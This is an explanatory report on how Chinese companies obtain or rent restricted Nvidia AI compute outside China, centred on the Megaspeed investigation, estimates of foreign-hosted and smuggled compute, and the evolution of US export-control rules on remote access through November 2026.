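- **Chips not yet installed.** In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center at Sedenak Tech Park, in the Malaysian state of Johor, and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes. This worried US officials because some companies show inspectors their hardware and ship it elsewhere afterwards. But Megaspeed had just received about $1 billion worth in three months, and it could easily have fallen behind with installation.
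- **Double counting.** A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import data.
- **Local resale.** Megaspeed could have sold or lent servers to another operator in the same country, which would leave no export record.
- **Errors in converting servers to chips.** If analysts had to estimate some chip numbers from prices, the total could be well off. At the $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid for its Blackwell racks, $4.6 billion would buy about 107,000 chips, or 29,000 fewer than the reported figure.

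The last explanation could account for much of the gap by itself, but only if the customs entries were too vague to count chips directly. The H800 entry was specific, so an error that large seems unlikely. Boxes from September 2024 do not explain a gap in late 2025 unless much of the later hardware was also waiting for installation. Unknown sites and diversion are still plausible.

Nvidia had inspected the data centers several times and said no chips were missing from them, according to Thairath. Bloomberg also reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia and Bloomberg could both have reported their counts accurately if Nvidia checked the chips against its own sales records and Bloomberg used customs data. Matching the serial numbers at each site against the import papers would show which count was incomplete.

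Repeated inspections provide more evidence than a single visit, but each shows only what was on site that day. Tom's Hardware mentions US cases, none involving Megaspeed, in which smugglers removed accelerators from servers after an inspection.

### Alibaba as the main tenant

Import data showed that Megaspeed had bought the chips, but not who used them. The human resources manager in Singapore said that most of the company's clients were Chinese but did not name any. Soon after the New York Times report of October 2025, *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, named Alibaba as the primary customer. The three review cloud companies for the research firm SemiAnalysis and had been tracking Megaspeed's construction in Malaysia. They could not get access to its cloud service for testing, as one would expect if a few large tenants used most of it.

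Bloomberg named Alibaba as a key client of Megaspeed's in December 2025. Alibaba had been hard to identify because of the Singaporean shell and Cayman Islands entity described in the documents Bloomberg reviewed. The shell is very probably Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), an Alibaba subsidiary that BIS put on the Entity List together with Megaspeed. An auditor who read Megaspeed's contracts might therefore have found only Apex, which has a generic business name, and would have had to trace two more levels of ownership to reach Alibaba.

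*US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will contest the listing. The denial could be true even if Apex rented most of Megaspeed's chips, because chips can be rented without being moved. Alibaba's demand also somewhat supports Megaspeed's defense, since a company with a large tenant ready to pay for chips in Malaysia has less need to smuggle them into China. But a real rental business does not rule out diversion, because some chips could have gone to China while others served Alibaba.

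The New York Times notes that remote service could be unlawful if Megaspeed supplied it on behalf of a Chinese company, so Megaspeed's ownership mattered even if every chip stayed where it was. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) describes how US investigators have looked into whether chips went to China without licenses and whether the company was Chinese in practice despite its registration in Singapore.

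### What the authorities and Nvidia did

US officials noticed Megaspeed quickly. The BIS visit in September 2024 came about three months after the first large shipments. Officials then told Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia about their concerns, but the purchases continued into 2025. According to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments, summarized in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list in June. The statement also reports that US and Singaporean officials inspected a site together and interviewed Alice Huang.

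The joint statement, dated 17 November 2026, probably explains why Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia, which had puzzled reporters a year earlier. In October 2025 Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that Megaspeed had placed no orders for months, but did not say why. It also said that its employees had visited that week, found no evidence of diversion and seen a "small commercial cloud". These statements may all have been accurate, since a company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution without having found any wrongdoing. But they omitted the most useful fact, that Nvidia itself had stopped selling to Megaspeed. In November 2026, about 17 months after the no-sell decision, Reuters found Megaspeed still listed in Nvidia's public directory of cloud partners.

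Megaspeed's public position has also changed. On 23 December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected and reviewed it over six months and confirmed there was no evidence of violations. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports the statement, along with Nvidia's later claim that the diversion allegations had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". But the US investigation was still open. The Commerce Department handed it to the Justice Department, which can bring criminal charges. By November 2026 Megaspeed was saying that it was investigating whether it had complied with export controls, according to AFP.

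Singapore's case is partly separate. China Money Network reports that authorities there have confirmed an investigation into corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. The home affairs ministry said it had not investigated Alice Huang over alleged ties to China. Misrepresentation might be easier to prove than diversion, because prosecutors could rely on what someone told a supplier when placing an order and would not need to find the chips. In February 2025, Singaporean police arrested nine people over misleading claims about where servers were going, in a case that involved other companies.

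On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The rule requires a license to supply them with anything subject to US export rules, with a presumption that BIS will refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that diversion occurred. That standard is much lower than a criminal court's, yet BIS took 26 months from its first known site visit to file the rule.

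The list also adds to what outsiders know about the group by naming MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Swiftdata alongside Apex, Megaspeed International, Speedmatrix and the Thai company. AFP says the list includes Megaspeed's parent company. This is probably Swiftdata, the only other Singaporean firm listed. If so, Swiftdata is presumably the shell that bought Megaspeed in November 2023.

The listing restricts new supplies but does not recover the chips that Megaspeed already has. Malaysia may have more influence over those. It was investigating Speedmatrix for possible diversion, and on the day of the listing it advised data centers to cut ties with companies on the US blacklist. A data center that followed the advice could stop Megaspeed from running the machines in its building. The machines would then have to be moved elsewhere, and the move would need monitoring.

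### How the Huang affair bears on the case

In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. Surveillance of her during the chip investigation had revealed a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). Jensen Huang then acknowledged to Nvidia that they had been intimate, and the company opened an investigation. China has denied that she was a spy, and Reuters could not verify the allegation, according to The Business Times.

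Even if the intelligence assessment is right, it doesn't show where any chip went. The relationship matters more for judging Nvidia's inspections, which were the main public evidence in Megaspeed's favor. Nvidia earned money from Megaspeed's purchases and, if the assessment is right, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed personal tie to a senior Megaspeed executive. No public evidence shows that Huang influenced the inspections, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But a verifier would have good reason not to rely on a supplier's inspections of its own large customer.

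The affair may also have put an important witness out of reach. Alice Huang, who left Megaspeed in 2025, probably knows why Huang Le Ltd. sold the company to Tan and who paid for it. The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say she is living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials.

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him as believing that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", while maintaining that Nvidia had complied with export controls. His admission concerned smuggling into China in general and does not establish that Megaspeed took part. The hearing may still produce evidence. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said in the opening statements that he would demand that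 Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia's inspection notes and sales records could show how many chips it counted, at which sites and out of what total.

### Which record revealed what

The table compares the date of each event with the date when the public could first read about it in the reports described here.

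| Fact | Date of event | Record or source | Public from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7Road's sale to a British Virgin Islands company | About March 2023 | Company records | December 2025 | About 33 months |
| Sale to Tan's shell company | November 2023 | Ownership documents | October 2025 | 23 months |
| First large chip shipments | June 2024 | Malaysian import records | October 2025 | 16 months |
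| Hardware still in boxes | September 2024 | People familiar with the US inspection | October 2025 | 13 months |
| Nvidia's no-sell decision | June 2025 | Joint statement of two US departments | November 2026 | 17 months |
| Gap between imports and chips seen | By November 2025 | Customs data and Nvidia's site checks | December 2025 | Unknown, as the gap has no known starting date |
| Alibaba's use of the chips | Starting date not public | Industry tracking, then documents that Bloomberg reviewed | Late 2025 | Unknown |

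Someone could have found the records earlier, since companies such as ImportGenius sell trade data and ownership filings existed from 2023, but they would have needed a reason to search for Speedmatrix or Megaspeed. US officials had one within about three months of the first large shipments. A verifier who routinely checked every large import of accelerators could probably have been as fast. Finding Alibaba was harder because its name was in neither the import records nor Megaspeed's ownership filings.

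Diversion remains unproved. The case for it consists of the gap, the boxes at one site and the suspicions of officials who, in October 2025, had no conclusive evidence. Even perfect import records could not settle the matter, because a smuggler would not file a truthful export declaration. Investigators would need to find chips in China with serial numbers from Megaspeed's purchases, or show that particular chips were no longer at any of its sites.

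Chinese control of Megaspeed is also unproved, though the evidence for it is somewhat stronger. Alice Huang kept running the company after her name no longer appeared in its paperwork, most of the directors were reportedly in China, and the registered owner was almost impossible to reach. Bank records, which police and prosecutors can obtain but reporters usually cannot, could show who paid for the shell company's purchase in 2023 and who received the profits.

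Even for Alibaba, no public record shows how many of the 136,000 chips it rented, for how long, or which models it trained on them.

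## How much compute is reached this way, and where is it?

Chinese firms probably rent the equivalent of about one million H100s outside China, most of them in Southeast Asia, but the true number could easily be half or twice that. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so outsiders estimate it from press reports, customs records, company budgets and lists of data centers. Some of the best-known figures are for chips smuggled into China, which are a separate quantity.

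### Two estimates of rented compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimates China's foreign-hosted compute at a median of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The unit compares chips by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The estimate comes from a simulation that drew from a range of possible sizes for each known or suspected foreign cluster. The biggest variable was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. The estimate also includes a multiplier for undiscovered access, and there is no good way to tell how large it should be.

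Public chip counts cover much less. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, puts Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan at 15,000 B200s. The table adds the other large clusters whose chip counts are known. For Megaspeed, it assumes that half the chips are Blackwells and that each of the rest is equivalent to an H100.

| Cluster | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
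| Megaspeed, Malaysia and Indonesia | 136,000 imported | About 240,000 |
| ByteDance through Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 planned | 90,000 |
| Tencent through Datasection, Japan | 15,000 | 37,500 |
| INF Tech through Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 | About 5,800 |

These come to about 370,000, a little over a third of ChinaTalk's median. That total may be too high, because ByteDance's cluster was still a plan when reporters described it and outsiders don't know how many of Megaspeed's chips served Chinese tenants. The rest of the estimate comes from clusters of uncertain size and the multiplier, so it could be too high or too low. None of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese companies.

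In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates a floor and a ceiling for Chinese use. The ceiling starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies without cloud services, which leaves about 16 million, and then the compute that US frontier labs use, which leaves 11 million. After sorting through a remaining group of Nvidia buyers, King arrives at about 9 million that someone could rent. This is far too high as an estimate of Chinese use, because customers all over the world use that compute. The floor of 670,000 H100-equivalents comes from rentals that journalists and others have reported. It misses any deal that stayed secret, though it could be too high if some reported clusters are smaller than planned. King thinks the real number is probably near the floor.

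The two estimates are fairly close, but they rely on much the same press reports, so their agreement is weak evidence. A companion article from ChinaTalk instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. It arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for everything China can use, at home and abroad, which matches the total from the first article. However, this figure depends heavily on what share of the chips is working at any moment. The article put that share at 20%, and each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. An error of six points would change the total by more than the whole estimate for rented compute.

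One million H100-equivalents is a lot for companies that cannot import the chips, but it is less than the roughly 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI has. Epoch AI also found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about one million of 20 million H100-equivalents. It notes that this figure excludes rentals, so renting another million could roughly double the compute Chinese companies can use.

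Chinese developers seem able to use the rented compute for large training runs, although ChinaTalk's analyst doubted this because of the delay in sending data to and from China. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the cluster, so a developer in Beijing can start a run and collect the results over a slow link. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have done parts of their large training runs on foreign clusters. China's limits on taking private data out of the country are probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

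### From dollars to training compute

Reports of these deals often give only a price or a number of chips. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is a good one to convert, because w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) gives both:

1. **Price per chip.** $2.5 billion divided by 36,000 chips is about $69,000 each, if the price includes servers and networking.
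2. **H100-equivalents.** At 2.5 per B200, the cluster equals 90,000 H100s.
3. **Power.** If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the cluster needs 72 megawatts.
4. **Training compute.** Suppose that each H100-equivalent can do 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, that the cluster achieves 40% of this, and that it trains one model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The total is 90,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 2.8 × 10^26 operations.

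That is 28 times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. INF's much smaller cluster in Jakarta would reach about 1.8 × 10^25 on the same assumptions. Tan says INF has enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be true of the largest models of 2026, but the cluster could still train a model past the EU's threshold in under two months.

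The price per chip is one of the weaker assumptions. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip for INF's cluster, and at that price $2.5 billion would buy 58,000 chips rather than 36,000. The type of chip can matter even more. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance use H20s in Southeast Asia, while TechSpot describes chips from the H100 and A100 families. ChinaTalk rates an H20 at about 0.15 of an H100, so 36,000 of them would equal 5,400 H100s instead of 90,000.

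### Budgets, customs data and building lists

Company chip budgets are a poor guide to where the chips will be. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* cites a South China Morning Post report that put ByteDance's budget for Nvidia chips at roughly $12 billion for 2025 and $14 billion for 2026. The 2026 plan depended on Nvidia being allowed to sell the chips into China, so much of that money was not meant for foreign clusters. A lower figure of $7 billion for 2025 is disputed. Such budgets probably overstate foreign-hosted compute when they include chips for use in China. They can also understate it, because a company that rents a cluster does not buy the chips in it.

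Customs data show which country the hardware entered. Taiwan, where manufacturers build many AI servers, exported $2.4 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, nearly 15 times as much as a year earlier, according to TrendForce (2025). Malaysia's imports of AI processors from February to April came to $5.33 billion, which would buy about 77,000 B200s at ByteDance's price per chip. These totals overstate Chinese use because they include hardware for American and local customers. Some of the hardware may also have left Malaysia again. Nvidia's accounts can't be used to locate it because the company reports revenue by billing location.

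Epoch AI has used customs records from around the world to estimate each country's share of AI compute. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These shares count a rented chip in the country that hosts it, so the estimate for China can be accurate and still understate what Chinese companies use.

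Lists of data centers have a different weakness in that they can overstate how much compute is reached this way. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis went through Malaysia's projects one by one and counted about 3 gigawatts of capacity under construction, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. If operators filled all of it with B200s at 2 kilowatts each, Malaysia would have 1.5 million of them, or 3.75 million H100-equivalents, which is more than ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese compute. The inventory is best read as an upper limit because many of these buildings will serve other customers, and some may open late or never.

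Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of data center capacity in the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia at 32% to 63%. The wide range suggests that the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a link. It could include capacity that a Chinese company leases to American tenants and miss capacity that a Malaysian operator leases to a hidden Chinese tenant.

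### Chips that reached China

SemiAnalysis is also the source of a much-quoted figure for diversion. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* on 12 November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China. They exclude the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and treat remote use separately. The number comes from the firm's commercial model of where every AI chip goes.

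Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted the figure into up to 1.5 million chips by assuming each draws one kilowatt, which is reasonable for H100s. If all the chips were B200s drawing 2 kilowatts each, there would be only 750,000, but they would provide as much compute as 1.9 million H100s.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) set out some of the public evidence in December. China records importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records exporting to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the machines must be AI servers because those from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000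 to $450,000 on average. That is consistent with the per-chip prices Indosat and ByteDance paid, at which an eight-chip server would cost about $350,000 to $560,000.

They count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026, excluding chips that Malaysian companies bought and rented out remotely. The $11 billion could overstate smuggling, because the US began considering licenses for H200 sales to China in January 2026 and a licensed H200 server might look the same as a smuggled one in customs data. It could also be too low, because smugglers have good reason to declare servers as something cheaper.

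Epoch AI's estimates are lower but cover an earlier period. Its median for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and it excludes cloud compute outside China. ChinaTalk's median for smuggled chips is 452,000. Both estimates rely partly on cases that prosecutors and reporters uncovered, so new cases can change them a lot. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges.

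*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, tests one route by comparing the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This is good evidence that goods left Malaysia without proper records, although different customs definitions could explain part of the gap. Estimates of rented compute that assume all of Malaysia's imports stayed there will count the smuggled chips as local capacity.

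### A map of the locations

The evidence of large-scale Chinese use is strongest for Malaysia. The country attracted RM123.5 billion in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Evidence for other countries ranges from a named tenant with a chip count to general remarks by analysts.

| Location | Reported Chinese use | Main gap in the evidence |
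|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller developers | How much of the capacity serves them |
| Singapore | Alibaba and ByteDance train models there; many intermediaries have their registered offices there | Size of the clusters |
| Indonesia | INF Tech's 2,304 chips; part of Megaspeed's hardware | Other tenants |
| Thailand | Moonshot, according to a White House official | The host, the data center and the number of chips |
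| Japan | Tencent's 15,000 B200s | Whether there are similar deals |
| Gulf and wider Middle East | Chinese demand for new data centers, according to SemiAnalysis | Named tenants |
| Brazil and India | The same pattern, according to SemiAnalysis | Named tenants |
| United States | ByteDance's rentals from Oracle | Total use |
| Europe | Smaller cloud companies open to Chinese customers | Almost everything |

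In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the AI Diffusion Rule, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle and Google. Both companies have data centers in many countries, so we can't tell from this where the machines are.

Southeast Asia offered Chinese firms several advantages. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, writes that American and Chinese technology companies wanted land, electricity and a foothold in fast-growing digital markets. Johor is also across a narrow strait from Singapore, which has banks and network connections but little land. Tax breaks may have helped, as they do for data centers in many countries.

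China has plenty of land and power, but Chinese firms needed a place where an operator could legally buy the newest Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese customer. Malaysia met both conditions until November 2026, and its trade ministry didn't treat the servers as controlled goods. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market. Many of them signed long contracts. Tan reports terms of five to seven years, which would have given operators and banks some confidence that the rent would cover the hardware.

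### Kimi K3 and the two lists

Thailand is included mainly because a White House official accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of using Nvidia chips through a party there. The official did not name the party. The Next Web, following Bloomberg, reports that the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. Kimi K3's high test scores don't show where Moonshot trained the model or how much compute it used, since developers can reach similar scores in different places and with very different amounts of compute.

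BIS's enforcement arm began its review a few days later, in August 2026. It listed countries with smuggling markets, which was normal work for export investigators. It also listed countries where Chinese firms used chips remotely, which was more unusual because this use was mostly legal and BIS might not have had the power to stop it. Commerce had earlier drafted a rule to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because it feared diversion, but then shelved it.

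A country can belong on both lists. Moonshot allegedly used chips that stayed in Thailand, while US officials suspect that a Bangkok firm passed Super Micro servers on to China. An analyst with only Thai import records could easily count the same chips twice, once as a rented cluster and once as smuggled goods. According to Garcia Herrero, the rule BIS issued in November covers chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The choice of countries may reflect the review, but it doesn't show which list each country was on.

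### The rush for capacity in November 2026

Chinese companies were trying to reserve more foreign compute shortly before the rule arrived. *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times on 12 November, cites three people familiar with the matter, who said that companies feared new restrictions because of the scandal around Jensen Huang. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in Nvidia capacity abroad, other firms had contacted data center operators about reserving capacity, and smaller AI labs were considering similar steps. The sources described only inquiries and internal discussions and named no company, so the report is better evidence of demand than of new clusters.

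The rule took effect a week later. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* predicts that Southeast Asia's data center industry will slow after two years of Chinese construction.

SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is unrelated to the similar figure of $11 billion in the firm's trade data, which covers hardware that went to China. Tencent's deal in Japan works out at $80,000 per chip. At that rate, $12.58 billion would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100-equivalents. The real number would be lower if the contracts ran longer than Tencent's, and some of the customers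 may not have been Chinese.

The estimates by King and ChinaTalk predate all this. Rented compute may have grown over the summer, but it could now shrink quickly because providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nanos and colleagues write that some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused lending to such projects. If those sales go through, lists of clusters from earlier in 2026 will have the wrong owners and tenants, and sometimes the wrong country.

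## What does US law require of data centers abroad?

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US license to send advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if they know it will rent large amounts of computing power (more than about 760 H100s can provide) to Chinese companies. Data centers that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. For almost 18 years before this requirement took effect, BIS held that renting out a computer was not an export, so US law restricted who could buy a chip but mostly not who could use it over a network.

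The US can regulate a data center in Malaysia because its Export Administration Regulations apply to certain goods wherever they are. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), these goods include all those of US origin and some foreign goods that contain enough US parts or come directly from US technology. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan is therefore still subject to US rules after a Malaysian company buys it.

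### Why renting did not count as exporting

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how US export regulations applied to cloud computing. The company said it could not see which programs its customers ran. BIS (2009) replied that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The service was therefore outside the regulations, and the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

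An American provider still needed a license if it knew that its service would directly help certain countries build missiles, or help anyone build chemical or biological weapons. BIS pointed out that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. The same definition now matters for ordinary AI rentals.

BIS confirmed its position in November 2014, when another company asked about software that customers use online without downloading. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) explained that no software leaves the country, because a foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back. Latham & Watkins notes that these opinions dealt with specific facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. But they were still in force when the US restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, so a Chinese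 company could generally rent an H100 even though it could not import one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have screened data center companies before they received chips. It included a new worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, mainly those with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 (Cleary Gottlieb, 2025). Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, and its H100 has about 15,800. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could have applied for a single authorization to build data centers almost anywhere, while companies from most other countries could have applied for authorization at specific locations. Small amounts of compute would have needed no license outside arms-embargoed countries.

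The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told the agency not to enforce it, as Reed Smith reports. BIS did not formally remove the text until November 2026. For those 18 months, the regulations contained requirements the government had said it would not enforce, and companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the announcement was itself legally a rule.

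On the day of the announcement, BIS also warned suppliers in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) that access to advanced chips for AI training could help China and other arms-embargoed countries with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A supplier could need a license to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train models for a Chinese company with such a purpose. Lawyers therefore considered INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta legal as long as INF stayed away from those two fields. The policy did not affect a Chinese company that trained an ordinary chatbot abroad, but a host would have had trouble telling that training apart from the restricted kind.

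### Did the law have a gap in 2025?

A separate dispute concerned Chinese companies that bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. Since 17 November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was in Malaysia. Alice Huang's company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean owner that same month, though the timing may be a coincidence.

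According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another section of the regulations and made it part of the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the 2023 requirement still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) quotes BIS as saying it had "received questions" about Chinese-owned companies in places where exports had needed no license before the Diffusion Rule. Malaysia and Singapore were two such places.

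BIS said on 31 May 2026 that the license requirement for companies with a Chinese ultimate parent had never lapsed. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that these companies need a license wherever they are. A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the requirements "have been in place since 2023" (Quartz, 2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants stronger controls, argues instead that BIS had partially suspended the controls, creating a loophole. A law firm's article on Mondaq agrees with BIS on the law but describes "industry-wide confusion" before the clarification.

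BIS probably has the better legal argument, because a press announcement does not repeal a regulation. But exporters had reason to believe that nobody would punish them, and some may have acted on that belief. investingLive (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a single industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries during that year. That would be a large share of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms probably rent abroad. FDD points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, though much of that hardware was for other customers.

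According to Hogan Lovells, the guidance allowed data centers that had received chips without a valid license to keep using them until BIS said otherwise. The guidance did not affect a company like Indosat, which has no Chinese parent and could legally buy chips to rent to a Chinese tenant.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to deal with rentals directly. The House of Representatives first passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. In March 2026 both bills were awaiting action by the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. No Senate vote has been publicly reported since.

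The bill would let BIS require a license for remote access, even when no chip is transferred. It defines remote access as use of a controlled item by a foreign person over a network, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The definition includes access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", so it could cover more than deliberate violations. BIS would still have to write the restrictions. Some might cover training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights, since the Senate version mentions these uses.

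Wise (2026) expects that cloud companies will need to check their customers more closely and keep better records of their transactions if the bill becomes law. BIS's January 2026 rule on sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China already requires exporters to identify their customers' remote end users in certain countries (Mayer Brown, 2026).

The bill still matters after the November 2026 rule because it would cover data centers in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill's aim as bringing some foreign use of US-hosted compute under export controls. The November rule applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it seems not to affect a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States, as ByteDance reportedly did from Oracle.

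### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule was coming and could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department issued the 132-page rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without first asking for comments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change it.

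BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centers "wherever located". Johnson describes the restrictions as applying in countries under US arms embargoes, but the rule uses the list of those countries to identify customers. A data center in Japan needs a license if it provides enough compute to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country on the list. BIS will consider applications case by case.

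**Threshold.** The license requirement applies when a data center provides access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the combined rating of the chips its Chinese customers can use. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator must add up "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Splitting a connected cluster between two buildings therefore doesn't avoid the requirement. It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together, since BIS refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. If it applies to each customer, a data center could serve ten unrelated Chinese firms without a license, provided each stayed just below the limit. BIS may clarify this in response to public comments.

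A supplier needs a license only if it knows at the time of the transaction that the chips will serve such customers. Ignoring obvious signs is no excuse, because awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. The Malaysian data center that asked a Chinese developer to switch to a local company would clearly have met this test, because it knew who the developer was, but Nvidia might not have met it. A convincing shell company can therefore both hide the tenant and protect the supplier from blame.

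BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This expectation goes further than the September 2025 rule, which covers companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. Alibaba's chain of companies would not help it avoid the license requirement, because the ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, but the data center would have difficulty finding that out.

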